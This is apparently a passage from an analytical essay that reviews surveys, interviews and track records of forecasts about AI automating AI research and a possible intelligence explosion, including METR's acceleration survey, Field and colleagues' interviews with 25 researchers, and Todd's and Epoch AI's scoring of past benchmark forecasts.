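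Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. If it had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to meet the condition. The last period that could count begins in January 2027.

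This is one of the few forecasts of acceleration with a number and a deadline, but the outcome may still be hard to judge. No single benchmark works for models so far apart in ability, so METR's definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts to decide when two models perform equally well. A lab could also meet the condition by buying far more chips. The forecasters thought computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply and that improvements after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

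The survey also asked how hypothetical test results would change the forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' rose only from 20 to 20.5. METR concluded that this result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. It might, but the groups were so small that one or two people could shift a median substantially. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

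The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5 percent, and the experts' were all above 18 percent. The gap remained even assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so detecting an acceleration would not bring agreement about what to do.

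### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed AI researchers about what they expected and why. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. They found ten through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and the rest through papers and workshops on closely related subjects. People who already took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept.

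Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though someone could think so and still consider an explosion unlikely. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself, which may be where Semafor got its figure of 23 out of 25. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

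The wording of the questions makes the answers hard to use as forecasts. The interviewers asked participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion and whether they were sceptical of parts of the idea, but gave no date or speed. In one version of the definition, the result is "exponential growth in AI capabilities", while in another it is explosive growth beyond our comprehension. The first is much easier to meet, because AI capabilities were already growing exponentially by some measures. The interviewers had also just asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a year, which may have influenced what participants imagined.

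Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while more of the academics saw major obstacles. Participants attributed this partly to what each group sees at work and partly to incentives, since companies benefit from bold claims and academics risk ridicule for discussing an intelligence explosion. Each group was small, so the difference is weak evidence at best.

The most useful answers for early detection are the milestones that participants said would change their minds. These included writing 10,000 lines of correct code at a time, completing tasks that take a person 40 hours, succeeding in mathematics competitions and raising researchers' productivity tenfold. AI has since passed several of these or come close. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026 models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours.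 People still disagree about whether an explosion is coming, because nearly all of these milestones concern what AI can do rather than whether its progress is speeding up further progress.

Red lines are agreed limits that should trigger a strong response. A forecasting researcher in the study used them to describe the difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. Secrecy would add to the problem. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. Outsiders might then not learn of a milestone until well after a company had reached it.

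### Errors in one direction

Nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion, so the record of forecasts covers only ordinary AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast from March 2025 was also too low. It predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but AI reached 94 percent by September.

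These errors bear on whether people can predict the pace of progress, not on the other kinds of unpredictability. They don't show that the pace is unpredictable, because we can correct forecasts that are wrong by a steady amount in one direction. Todd finds that people would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Errors that scattered widely in both directions would be better evidence that nobody can foresee the pace.

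Forecasting errors have not been that steady. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with the results, and most of the forecasts were fairly close.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |

So a forecaster who had learned to add a large correction would have overshot on mathematics in 2025. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic effects. By 2026 some economic forecasts were too low as well. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised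 revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

A long list of forecasts that were too low may also reflect a single surprise. If the pace of AI progress doubles once, forecasts that extended the old trend will be too low on every benchmark at once. Forecasters can adjust to the new pace and be right the following year, but if the pace keeps rising, their adjusted forecasts will be too low again. Repeated underestimates despite such adjustments would therefore be a sign of continuing acceleration, though higher spending could be the cause. Eighteen months is too short to see whether that is happening.

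The groups that did best recently may also have been lucky, because people who always expect fast progress look like good forecasters whenever progress is fast. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed traced their scepticism partly to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Optimists in 1965 expected Good's ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.
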